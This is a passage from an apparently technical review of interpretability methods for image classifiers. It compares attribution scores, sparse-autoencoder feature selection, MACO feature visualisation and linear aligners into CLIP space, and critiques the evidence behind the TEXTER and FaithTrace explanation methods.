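| Gradient times activation | Activity times the gradient at the image | 0 |
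| Attribution patching, reference zero | Estimated effect of setting the unit to zero, from the same gradient | 0 |
| Direct ablation | Measured effect of setting the unit to zero | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Activity times the average gradient on the path from zero | 5 |
| Shapley value | Average gain from adding the unit, over all possible orders | 5 |

The gradient at the image is zero because the sum of the activities is already past the point where it affects the score. Ablating one unit also changes nothing, because the other is still active. On the path from zero, the gradient is 10 for the first half and zero for the second, so each unit gets 5. The Shapley value is also 5, because whichever unit is added first raises the score by 10 and the other adds nothing. The zeros correctly show that removing either unit alone would not change the score, and the fives divide the credit equally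 between two units that have the same effect.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Gradient times activation needs one backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients needs one per step. Direct ablation needs a forward pass for every unit. Unless the function has a simple form, exact Shapley values require trying every subset of units, which is impossible with 614 units.

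Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared some of these methods on SAE features, including SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values. With a linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation gave identical results, as they must mathematically. The same holds for an image classifier's linear head, so if all three methods select the same six units there, their agreement is not independent evidence for the selection. The experiments used the language model GPT-2 and film reviews. The attributions explained a separate probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2's own output, so the weak match between the two is little evidence about a method that explains a classifier's own head.

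Attribution patching can use a unit's mean activity as its reference instead of zero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers, does this and selects the 50 units per class with the largest absolute effect. With a zero reference, an inactive unit always contributes zero, but with a mean reference, the absence of an expected feature can count. If the forked-tail unit has a mean activity of 0.3 and is inactive on the swallow photograph, its contribution is (0 − 0.3) × 2.0 = −0.6. Selecting units by absolute effect is less suitable for explaining a prediction, since it also picks units that lowered the class score.

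### Attribution patching and the logit lens in CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared several scores on CLIP. The choice of score matters even in CLIP's last layer, because the model's output for an image and a text is a cosine similarity, which is not a linear function of the units. They trained a TopK SAE with 30,000 units, 64 of them active at a time, on the class token after the last transformer block. They kept the reconstruction error as an extra term in the sum, so their scores refer to CLIP's actual output.

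One of the rivals was the logit lens, a popular technique from research on language models. It takes the direction of a single unit, passes it through the rest of the model as if nothing else were active, and measures how well the result matches the text. The answer is the same for every image. Dreyer and colleagues show that the contribution by attribution patching is, apart from a positive scaling factor and a small approximation,

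$$a_j\,\big(L_j - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\big),$$

where $L_j$ is the logit-lens score, $y$ is the similarity between image and text, $v_j$ is the unit's direction in CLIP's shared space and $x$ is the image's vector there. The logit lens thus leaves out both the unit's activity and the correction after the minus sign.

The correction is needed because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Suppose an image matches a text at 0.3, and a unit's direction matches the text at 0.2 and the image at 0.8. The bracket comes to 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.04. The unit matches the text when taken alone, yet it lowers the similarity, because it pulls the image's vector towards something that fits the text less well than the image already does. (A classifier with a linear head needs no such correction. There the counterpart of the logit lens is $w_c \cdot d_j$, the effect per unit of activity.)

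To test the scores, the team took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, switched off the ten highest-ranked units one after another and recorded the similarity to the class name. They did this with rankings for each image and with rankings averaged over a class. *From What to How* summarises each test by the area under the resulting curve, where a lower number means that the similarity fell faster:

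| Ranking | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|
| Random order of active units | 25.3 to 25.7 |
| Activation alone | 19.2 to 21.5 |
| Logit lens alone | 20.0 |
| Methods that combine activity and effect | 16.6 to 17.7 |

The last row covers gradient times activation, integrated gradients and activation times the logit lens, and the differences among them are small. Integrated gradients did better when many units were deleted, but took roughly ten times as much computation. In the two largest CLIP models, the effect of the first deletion suggested that the most active unit may contribute nothing to the output or even counteract it.

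Selecting units by contribution may also favour those that are easier to describe. Most of the 17,455 units the team examined had top images that looked rather different from one another. But units with more similar top images tended to be more active on them (a correlation of 0.75), and a very active unit is more likely to make a large contribution.

### The choice of six

Yamauchi and colleagues give no reason for keeping six units. They don't report results for other numbers of units or a test in which they switch the six off. Six is about 1% of both the 614 active SAE features and the 512 entries in ResNet-18's feature vector.

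With a linear head, TEXTER users could measure what share of the evidence for the class comes from the six units by dividing the sum of the units' contributions by the sum of all positive contributions. If the share is only 10%, the explanation may describe the six units perfectly and still miss most of what produced the score. The share is likely to vary between images, so instead of fixing the number of units, one could add units until they cover half of the positive contributions and report how many that took. But some images would then need dozens of units, which no short phrase could describe.

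### Switching off neurons and covering regions

When a unit feeds directly into a linear head, setting it to zero lowers the logit by exactly the unit's contribution, so measuring the change in the logit only repeats the calculation of that contribution. The test can still show whether the prediction changes. Experiments are more informative when the units are in earlier layers or when researchers change the image.

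Wojciechowski and colleagues did both in 2024, using the neurons of a ResNet-18 and no SAE. They selected ten neurons per image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing it among the neurons of each layer. In the first experiment, described earlier, readers of the resulting text chose neurons to switch off. In the second, annotators used white rectangles to cover the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image's area. In the third, they covered everything else.

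| Explanation | Neurons switched off | Mentioned parts covered | Everything else covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of Wojciechowski and colleagues | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| Image captions | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| NLX-GPT, a generator trained on human explanations | 19% | 60% | 84% |

The figures are the shares of predictions that changed. A high share is good in the first two experiments, and a low share is good in the third.

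The neuron experiment is the most convincing of the three. Switching off the neurons chosen with the pipeline's text lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.34, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for the other texts. The probability also kept falling as the team switched off more of these neurons, whereas with the other texts nearly all of the small effect came from the first neuron. The region experiments are harder to interpret. Covering the parts mentioned in a caption already changed half of the predictions, so part of the 88% must come from the crude intervention. Showing only the parts mentioned in the pipeline's text changed two thirds of the predictions, so either those parts were not enough or the white surroundings disrupted the classification. The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of 41.4%, so many of its predictions may have been easy to overturn.

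### When suppressing a feature changes nothing

The same two kinds of intervention gave very different results in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature map has 7 × 7 positions, and an SAE with 8,192 features decomposed the vector at each position. Sharma then picked eight features that seemed to show recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows or biplane struts, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was most active.

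| Intervention | Drop in the logit of the true class | Drop in the margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around it | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches elsewhere | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |

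The logit drops from suppressing features are measured relative to the SAE's reconstruction, so they exclude damage from the reconstruction itself. The effects of blurring and suppression differ most for a feature that responds mainly to the fairings under the wing flaps. Blurring the area around this feature changed 54% of predictions, while suppressing it everywhere lowered the logit by 0.012.

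Sharma concludes that the features help to locate important regions but that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features and positions. This is plausible, since blurring nine patches damages every feature in the area. But Sharma chose the features by eye rather than by their contribution to the logit. Only average pooling and the classifier's final layers follow this feature map, so the drop after suppressing a feature should be close to its contribution. The experiment therefore shows that these eight features contributed little, but not whether the features with the largest contributions would also have been too weak to change a prediction.

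Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, found single features that mattered a great deal. Flovik trained SAEs on the final features of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. In the ResNet, each class had one dominant feature. Flovik suppressed such a feature by shrinking the weights of the head:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|).$$

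Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the entry for neuron $j$ in the feature's decoder direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppressing the dominant "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to near zero and left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged. The results for the transformer were similar.

The results differ from those of the aircraft study partly because of the intervention. Flovik's edit weakens every signal that passes through the affected neurons, including signals from other features. If $c_j$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2, the neuron no longer influences the classes. Setting one SAE feature to zero is a much smaller change. The task also matters, because one strong feature can separate churches from golf balls, while 70 families of aircraft differ in many small details.

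A weaker feature in the same study responded to tower shapes, both in churches and in old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches. Flovik attributes this to other features, such as steeples and stained glass, that the classifier can still use to recognise churches. An explanation of a church prediction could therefore truthfully mention the tower even though the classifier would have recognised the church without it.

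### Whether another autoencoder would give the same units

SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. If the selected units change with the seed, an explanation may describe one training run of the SAE more than the classifier. Flovik found that the set of features varied across ten initialisations, but the effect of suppressing a class's dominant feature stayed consistent.

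Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, examined ordinary features as well as dominant ones. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of an image encoder and matched each sampled feature with a partner in each of the other SAEs, choosing the matches that made the decoder directions agree as closely as possible overall. Li then removed each feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. A partner whose removal had exactly half the effect in the same direction would just pass.

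| Encoder and layer | SAE features | Active per vector | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Chance does not explain these passes, since no pair passed when Li matched features with SAEs whose directions had stayed random, or shuffled the partners among trained features. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions still failed, because two features can have similar directions but respond to different parts of an image. The failures were also not simply due to the second SAE splitting a feature into several. Replacing the partner with a fitted combination of all the features in the second SAE raised the number of passes only slightly, for example from 1,790 to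 1,852 of 2,560 pairs in the third setting.

These figures are an indirect warning for TEXTER. When Li used 6,144 features instead of 3,072 on layer 11 of DINOv2, the share of passing pairs fell from 70% to 41%. TEXTER's SAE for a 768-number vector also has 6,144 features, and more of them are active than in Li's worst setting. But Li trained on only 4,000 images, used ReLU SAEs and studied encoders without a class score. TEXTER's six units are also not a random sample, and units with large contributions may be more stable, as Flovik's dominant features were. One could check this by training several SAEs on the same classifier and keeping only the phrases that recur.

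### What a weak ablation effect can mean

A selected unit may be the right choice even if switching it off hardly changes the output, for example because another unit is redundant with it. In the example with $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, removing either unit alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both eliminates the entire score of 10. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects therefore reveals the redundancy. When the units feed directly into a linear head, their effects on the logit always add up exactly, so redundancy shows only in the prediction. If a class leads by 3 and two features each contribute 2 to that margin, the class still leads by 1 when one feature is removed but trails by 1 when both are.

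When the evidence is spread over many features, say 100 that contribute 0.1 each, the score falls slowly and steadily as more of them are removed, and no group of six stands out. An explanation based on the top six would then be accurate about only a small part of the evidence, which would be clear from the share of the positive contributions that those six cover.

If another group of the same size has a larger effect, the wrong features were probably selected. For a fair comparison, the control features should be about as active as the selected ones. Sharma's randomly chosen features produced drops of almost exactly zero, probably because most of them were inactive on the image, and removing an inactive feature has no effect.

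Ablation may also miss evidence, such as evidence in the reconstruction error. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes another case in small artificial networks. When a network stores two properties in exactly opposite directions, an SAE feature may become active for one and remain at zero for the other. Removing the feature then has no effect when the second property is present, but shifting the network's activations along the feature's direction changes that property strongly and specifically. Ablation and TEXTER's selection by contribution would both miss such a direction, while a measure of sensitivity could find it.

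## Picturing the selected units, and what changes for transformers

After TEXTER picks six units, it must convert them into something CLIP can compare with phrases. The aligner takes a complete feature vector as input and was trained on the feature vectors of real images. TEXTER therefore optimises a synthetic picture, the concept image, until it strongly activates the six units, and then runs it through the classifier's encoder. Yamauchi and colleagues treat the resulting feature vector as the decision-critical part of the original vector.

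The SAE's decoder could instead turn the six activities directly into a vector, $\sum_{j \in U} a_j d_j$, which the aligner could map without a picture. This would preserve how active each unit was on the photograph, but the vector might not resemble anything a real image produces. The TEXTER paper does not test this, so it is unclear how much using a picture improves the words.

### How MACO makes a picture

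Feature visualisation makes a picture that activates a chosen part of a network. The method starts from an arbitrary image, computes how the activation depends on each pixel, changes the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the network but mean nothing to a person. Researchers have tried penalising fine patterns, requiring the image to keep its effect when shifted or rotated, and searching only among pictures that a generative model can produce. Generative models give the most realistic results, but nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

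TEXTER uses magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to avoid both problems. MACO works on the Fourier transform of the image, which describes it as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). For example, two waves of height 1, one with twice the frequency of the other, add up to a bright spot of height 2 where their crests coincide. If we shift the faster wave by half its length, the highest point is only 1.125, and a dark spot of depth −2 appears. The magnitudes are the same in both cases, so the phases alone determine what appears and where.

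When Fel and colleagues applied an older Fourier method to a vision transformer, its pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than natural images do. MACO rules this out by fixing the magnitudes and adjusting only the phases, which also matter more than magnitudes for how people recognise objects. In TEXTER, the procedure is as follows:

1. Average the magnitude of every wave over a large set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and keep these values fixed.
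2. Choose arbitrary starting phases and combine them with the magnitudes into an image.
3. Cut out a random part of the image, enlarge it and add a little noise.
4. Run the result through the classifier's encoder and the SAE's encoder, and add up the activities of the six units.
5. Compute how the sum depends on each phase, and shift the phases so that the sum rises.
6. Repeat from step 3, for 512 iterations in total.

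In symbols, MACO looks for the phases

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_{j \in U} a_j\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big),$$

where $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, $\tau$ is the random cropping and noise, and $U$ is the set of six units.

The crops and noise keep the image natural but weaken the activation. When Fel and colleagues maximised a transformer's class logits without either, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less similar to real ones.

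They also tested whether the pictures help people by showing 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asking which copy would activate a given class unit more. Participants who had seen MACO pictures of the unit did better than those who had seen pictures from the older method. The older pictures gave no significant advantage over no pictures. Overall, a vision transformer was harder to understand than two convolutional networks.

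Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic picture does not necessarily explain the network. To reveal a spurious feature, a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, which MACO does not allow. For example, if a classifier relied on a faint, regular pattern left by a particular camera, MACO could not make that pattern's waves stronger than they are in an average photograph.

### What the concept image leaves out

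The photograph affects the target of the optimisation only through the choice of units. Suppose one photograph shows a cat's face in close-up and another shows a cat on a distant roof, and TEXTER selects the same six units for both. The target is then the same, and the two concept images differ only because of the random elements in the procedure. The target does not include how active each unit was on the photograph or where in the scene the evidence lay. (The photograph also influences the list of candidate phrases, but that is a separate step.)

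The target also ignores how much each unit contributed, because TEXTER ranks units by contribution but then maximises the plain sum of their activities. Suppose the first unit contributed 5 to the cat logit and the sixth 0.5. If an image can easily raise the sixth unit's activity to 40 but can hardly raise the first's above 6, the concept image will mainly show what the sixth unit encodes. Multiplying each activity by its effect on the logit, $w_c \cdot d_j$, would make the target a sum of contributions and reduce this problem.

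The target does not suppress the other units either. With about 614 units active, the roughly 608 that TEXTER did not select can also shape the concept image. Yamauchi and colleagues concede in the FaithTrace paper that such images may include elements not directly involved in the decision.

MACO can stay closer to a particular photograph. To check the directions that FaithTrace assigns to phrases, Yamauchi and colleagues took a photograph's own feature vector $z$, moved it a distance of 100 in the direction $\hat v$ of a phrase, and looked for an image whose features matched the result:

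$$\min_{x'} \big\|f(x') - (z + 100\,\hat v)\big\|^2.$$

Sandy colours and feather-like structures became prominent with "sandy-colored plumage", and rock-like textures became prominent with "perched on rock". Two photographs with the same important units would lead to different pictures here, because the target includes the rest of each feature vector. However, there are few published examples, and FaithTrace does not use the pictures to choose its words.

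MACO also tends to fill an image with repetitions of one pattern. One likely reason is that the optimisation rewards any random crop that activates the units, which encourages the same pattern everywhere. To keep the repetition from affecting the words, Yamauchi and colleagues take six random crops from near the middle of the concept image. Each crop's sides are 25–30% as long as the image's, so it covers 6–9% of the area. They enlarge each crop to the classifier's input size, run it through the encoder and the aligner, and average the six similarity scores for every phrase. They do not report how the words would change without the crops.

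### The test with and without an autoencoder

To find out whether concept images preserve the features behind a prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues fed them back to the classifier. They used 1,000 ImageNet test images, five from each of 200 classes, and five classifiers. Two of these have encoders trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which uses no labels. For every photograph they made one concept image from the SAE's features and one from raw neurons, and measured the following:

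- **Top-1 and top-5 agreement:** how often the class predicted for the photograph ranks first, or among the first five, for the concept image.
- **Confidence ratio:** the probability of that class on the concept image divided by its probability on the photograph.
- **Logit cosine:** the cosine similarity between the two full lists of class logits.

| Classifier | SAE | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 agreement | Confidence ratio | Logit cosine |
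|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | no | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | yes | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ViT | no | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| ViT | yes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
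| DINO ViT-S/8 | no | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | yes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

For the two transformers, the procedure nearly always fails without the SAE and nearly always works with it. For all three convolutional networks, the SAE lowers the agreement. Yamauchi and colleagues describe the decreases as small, which is fair for the two ordinary ResNets but not for DINO ResNet-50, where agreement falls from 0.79 to 0.48. A user with a convolutional network would do better to leave the SAE out. Yamauchi and colleagues still used it for all five classifiers when they later compared TEXTER with FaithTrace.

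They attribute the low scores without an SAE to the entangled features of transformers. Another possible cause is the sign problem described earlier, which ResNets do not have. When a neuron's activation and class weight are both negative, raising the activation lowers the score of the class that the image is supposed to show. An SAE's active units are positive in practice if TopK keeps only the largest tenth of the scores, so part of the jump from 0.11 to 0.99 may come from avoiding the sign problem. One could check this without an SAE by maximising each neuron's activation times its class weight.

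### What a high agreement shows

Agreement is partly built into the procedure. TEXTER picks units because they raise the score of a class and then makes an image that activates them, so the classifier should assign the image to that class. The optimisation can still fail, as it did for the transformers without an SAE, even when MACO maximises the class logit directly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that classifiers recognised the intended class in only 29% of MACO images made this way for a ResNet-50, and in 44% and 25% for two large vision transformers. An agreement of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the optimisation worked.

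Top-1 agreement is much weaker evidence that the concept image depicts what the classifier used in a particular photograph. If TEXTER used one stock picture of a cat for every cat prediction, and the classifier recognised it, top-1 agreement would be perfect. Swapping the concept images of two cat photographs would not change the agreement, even if the classifier had relied on whiskers in one and a tail in the other.

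The logit cosine is more informative because it compares the scores of all 1,000 classes. Suppose three classes have logits of (10, 8, 1) on a photograph and (10, 1, 8) on its concept image. The first class has the highest logit both times, but the cosine is only 116/165 = 0.70 because the runner-up has changed. Among the five classifiers with an SAE, ViT has the highest agreement (0.99) and the lowest cosine (0.44). Some loss of similarity is intended, since the concept image should omit whatever in the photograph did not matter to the prediction. But Yamauchi and colleagues give no baseline, such as the cosine between two photographs of the same class, so it is hard to say whether 0.44 is low.

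The paper and its supplement also do not compare the trained SAE with a random dictionary or with principal components, the directions along which the feature vectors vary most. This control is needed because a rough calculation suggests that a random dictionary might do quite well. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.036, positive or negative, with the weights of a class. Adding up the six of 614 random directions that are most similar to the weights of a chosen class gives a similarity of about 0.23 to those weights, more than six times the typical value for an unrelated class. An image that activated these six directions might therefore get the right label even if none of them had a meaning. The calculation ignores similarities between related classes and does not test whether MACO could find such an image.

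The paper and supplement also never compare the final words with and without the SAE. Every table that rates TEXTER's explanations uses concept images made with the SAE. The claim that an SAE is crucial for transformers therefore rests on the agreement test. But a good concept image does not guarantee good words. DINO ViT-S/8 reached an agreement of 0.89, yet in the later FaithTrace experiments, moving its features towards TEXTER's phrases slightly lowered the class logit on average.

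In the supplement, Yamauchi and colleagues recommend treating low scores on this test as a warning. That is a good use of the test, because there is little reason to trust words taken from an image that the classifier assigns to another class. With the SAE, checking top-1 agreement would flag about 1% of the explanations for ViT and about half of those for DINO ResNet-50.

### Objections to feature visualisation

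Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise more general objections in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They gave Inception-V1, a convolutional network, a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. The manipulated unit then passes on, for example, the signal of a feather unit when the input is a photograph and that of a donut unit when it is synthetic. Its visualisation shows a donut, although the unit still responds to feathers in photographs. With such circuits for every class, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

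A second trick needs no detector. Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that are inactive at normal levels of activation and dominate above them. All 512 units of one layer in a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues did not try either trick on MACO images or SAE features. But TEXTER takes its words from a synthetic picture, so in principle a company could supply a classifier whose explanations contain respectable evidence that the classifier does not use.

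For ordinary networks, they proposed checking whether a visualisation of the class "cat" activates roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in the intermediate layers as well as the last one. They scaled the similarity so that photographs of different classes score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of Inception-V1, and their scores rose only in the last third.

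This result is limited evidence against TEXTER. Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures from the older Fourier method on a convolutional network, and TEXTER uses only the final feature vector, where the similarity is higher. But the aligner was trained on photographs. If the earlier layers process a concept image in an unusual way, its final feature vector may have a combination of values absent from the aligner's training data. The TEXTER paper does not check for this, though doing so would take little compute.

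Their third objection is mathematical. Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. Without further assumptions, the best prediction we can guarantee for any other image is the midpoint between the two extremes, which can be wrong by half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds even if we know the unit belongs to a neural network. For example, two units might both respond most strongly to a picture of an orange striped cat, one because of the stripes and the other because of the colour. Their visualisations would be identical, but only one would respond to a zebra. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it is compatible with the finding that MACO pictures helped people predict a unit's behaviour. But the ambiguity in the cat example is ordinary, and TEXTER's words depend on choices like the one between "striped fur" and "orange fur".

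Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm what it does, and always looking at real images as well. TEXTER goes against this advice, since its words come from the synthetic picture alone. Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward, either giving up the search for maximal activation or building networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable.

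VITAL takes the first approach, although it is not a direct reply to them. Görgün and colleagues look for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. These are training images when the target is a class, or the image patches that activate a unit most when the target is an inner unit. They also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass, for instance, should not appear in the picture of a beak unit merely because birds often stand on grass. The classifiers correctly labelled 99.9% of the class pictures made for the ResNet-50, and 99.8% and 89.6% of those made for the two transformers. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions matched the true class better with VITAL than with other methods.

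But when a method matches the statistics of real images, a recognisable picture is weaker evidence about the network. If the reference images for "cat" contain sofas, a sofa in the picture may come from those images rather than from anything the classifier uses. The relevance weights are meant to prevent this, but they depend on another approximate attribution method. Görgün and colleagues did not test VITAL as a replacement for MACO in TEXTER.

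### Changing one feature in a real photograph

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, introduced RecSAEI, which starts from a real photograph and changes one SAE feature at a time. It needs a decoder that can turn a transformer's patch vectors back into an image. If feature $k$ has activity $a_{p,k}$ on patch $p$, RecSAEI scales that activity by a factor $\gamma$ and adds only the difference to the original patch vector $h_p$:

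$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,a_{p,k}\,d_k.$$

For a feature with an activity of 2, a factor of 4 adds $6\,d_k$ to the vector, and a factor of 0 subtracts $2\,d_k$, which removes the feature. The rest of the vector stays the same, so the edit introduces no SAE reconstruction error. RecSAEI changes only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activity, with a minimum of four, then runs them through the rest of the encoder and decodes the result. A viewer can then compare versions of the photograph with the feature weakened and strengthened.

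One feature was most active on photographs of birds with pale tail feathers, but those photographs would also fit a feature for the tail's pose or for birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour. A concept image would not separate these possibilities as well, because it may contain everything that tends to activate the feature.

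In a transformer, TEXTER's SAE usually works on the class token, which the decoder cannot use. RecSAEI therefore raises a class-token feature by changing the patch vectors. It computes the gradient $g_p$ of the feature with respect to each patch vector, scores every patch feature $k$ by $\sum_p |a_{p,k}\, g_p \cdot d_k|$, and moves the patch vectors along a combination of the highest-scoring features' directions. Moving them directly along the gradient works badly. In one comparison, this raised the class-token feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after the picture was decoded and encoded again, the feature was 18.5 below its original value. With 256 patch features, RecSAEI raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding.

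To test whether such pictures reveal what a feature encodes, Gu and colleagues used two encoders (DINOv3 and SigLIP 2) and four datasets (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet), and sampled 1,000 patch features for each combination of encoder and dataset. For each feature, they chose five pairs of images that were similar overall but activated it to very different degrees. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, received some form of explanation of the feature and had to say which image in each pair activated it more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

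| Explanation of the feature | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average of the eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 59.0% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Images with high activity | 61.0% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| High-activity images and interventions | 63.8% | 72.3% | 67.5% |
| High- and low-activity images | 67.9% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| High- and low-activity images and interventions | 69.2% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

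Most of the improvement comes from showing images with low activity, which adds about five points to the average and requires no new method. The interventions add about one more point. They raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 0.7 points for DINOv3 on ImageNet. Even with all the evidence, the model was wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs on average. Gu and colleagues also excluded features with more than 20% of their activity on the background, so the results provide little evidence about the features that matter most in a search for shortcuts.

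The edits are not fully reliable. When Gu and colleagues encoded the edited pictures again, patch features had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Class-token features had done so 87.0% of the time. A person may therefore see a whiter tail in an edited picture even though the feature's activation in the encoder has decreased.

RecSAEI shows what a feature encodes, not whether it influenced a prediction, so it could replace TEXTER's concept image but not its selection of units. One could select units by their contribution, then weaken and strengthen each one in the photograph itself, which would restore the scene information that TEXTER discards. This would require a decoder for the classifier's own encoder. Such a decoder has learned what natural images look like, so it might add details that the feature does not encode.

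In a smaller experiment with 200 features from one of the bird datasets, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra the high- and low-activity images either directly or as a one-sentence description that the model had written from them. It was right 69.4% of the time with the images and 67.3% with the sentence. Adding the interventions raised accuracy with images to 72.9% but barely changed accuracy with the sentence, which was 67.1%. The images contained a distinction that the model could use when it saw them, but that its one-sentence descriptions did not convey.

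## Translating features into words through CLIP

To find words for the concept image, TEXTER maps the image's features into CLIP's space with the aligner from Text-To-Concept. FaithTrace uses the same map.

### Fitting the aligner

Every training image goes through both the classifier's encoder $f$ and CLIP's image encoder $E$, which produces two vectors for the same picture. Moayeri and colleagues look for the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that best predict the second vector from the first:

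$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big\|W f(x) + b - E(x)\big\|^2.$$

Fitting the map is ordinary linear regression, done once for each of the 512 numbers in CLIP's vector, and it requires no labels or text. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map linear because a more flexible one might change what the features mean.

They fitted it on the ImageNet training images. In a side experiment whose target was another vision network instead of CLIP, a random fifth of those images was roughly enough. Yamauchi and colleagues use a fifth, about 256,000 images, for TEXTER.

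Moayeri and colleagues tested linear maps between many pairs of models, including ResNets and vision transformers trained with and without labels. Many of the maps accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the target features. Mapping into CLIP's space worked better than mapping out of it, because CLIP's vectors contain fewer numbers to predict from than those of most of the other models.

Further tests checked whether the aligned features lie near the right words. Transformers trained on ImageNet without any labels could sort pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy by choosing the category name closest to the aligned features. Most models could barely read digits this way. In a test with 28 labelled attributes, a picture with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. The scores were most reliable for parts of objects and least reliable for colours.

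An aligner can also be trained to classify ImageNet pictures by their class names. The regression was about 5 percentage points less accurate than this method on tasks related to ImageNet but 11 points more accurate on unrelated ones. That favours regression for explanations, which need many words that aren't class names.

### What the aligner loses and adds

A ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048 numbers, which the aligner maps linearly to 512. The features can therefore change in at least 1,536 independent directions without changing the aligned vector. If the class score depends on one of these directions, no phrase can reflect that dependence. The good zero-shot results show that much of the useful information survives, but not how much of the information behind a particular logit does.

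The aligner can also add things that the classifier never encoded, because regression exploits any correlation in the training images. Suppose a classifier has one feature that is 1 for goldfish and 0 for everything else, and CLIP has one that is 1 when there is an aquarium. If 80% of the goldfish photographs show an aquarium and no other photographs do, the best linear prediction is

$$\text{aquarium} = 0.8 \times \text{goldfish}.$$

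A goldfish in a pond would then get an aquarium value of 0.8, even though the classifier has no information about aquariums. FaithTrace's output of "glass aquarium" for a goldfish photograph might have the same cause, since moving the features towards "aquarium" would also move them towards "goldfish" and raise the class score. Editing the aquarium out of the photograph and measuring the change in the logit would be a better test of whether the classifier uses the aquarium.

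Moayeri and colleagues suggest deriving the aligner from the classifier's head instead of from images. They would solve for a map that makes CLIP's vectors for the class names reproduce the head's weights. This might preserve the classifier's behaviour better, but they left it for future work.

### Mapping text towards the classifier

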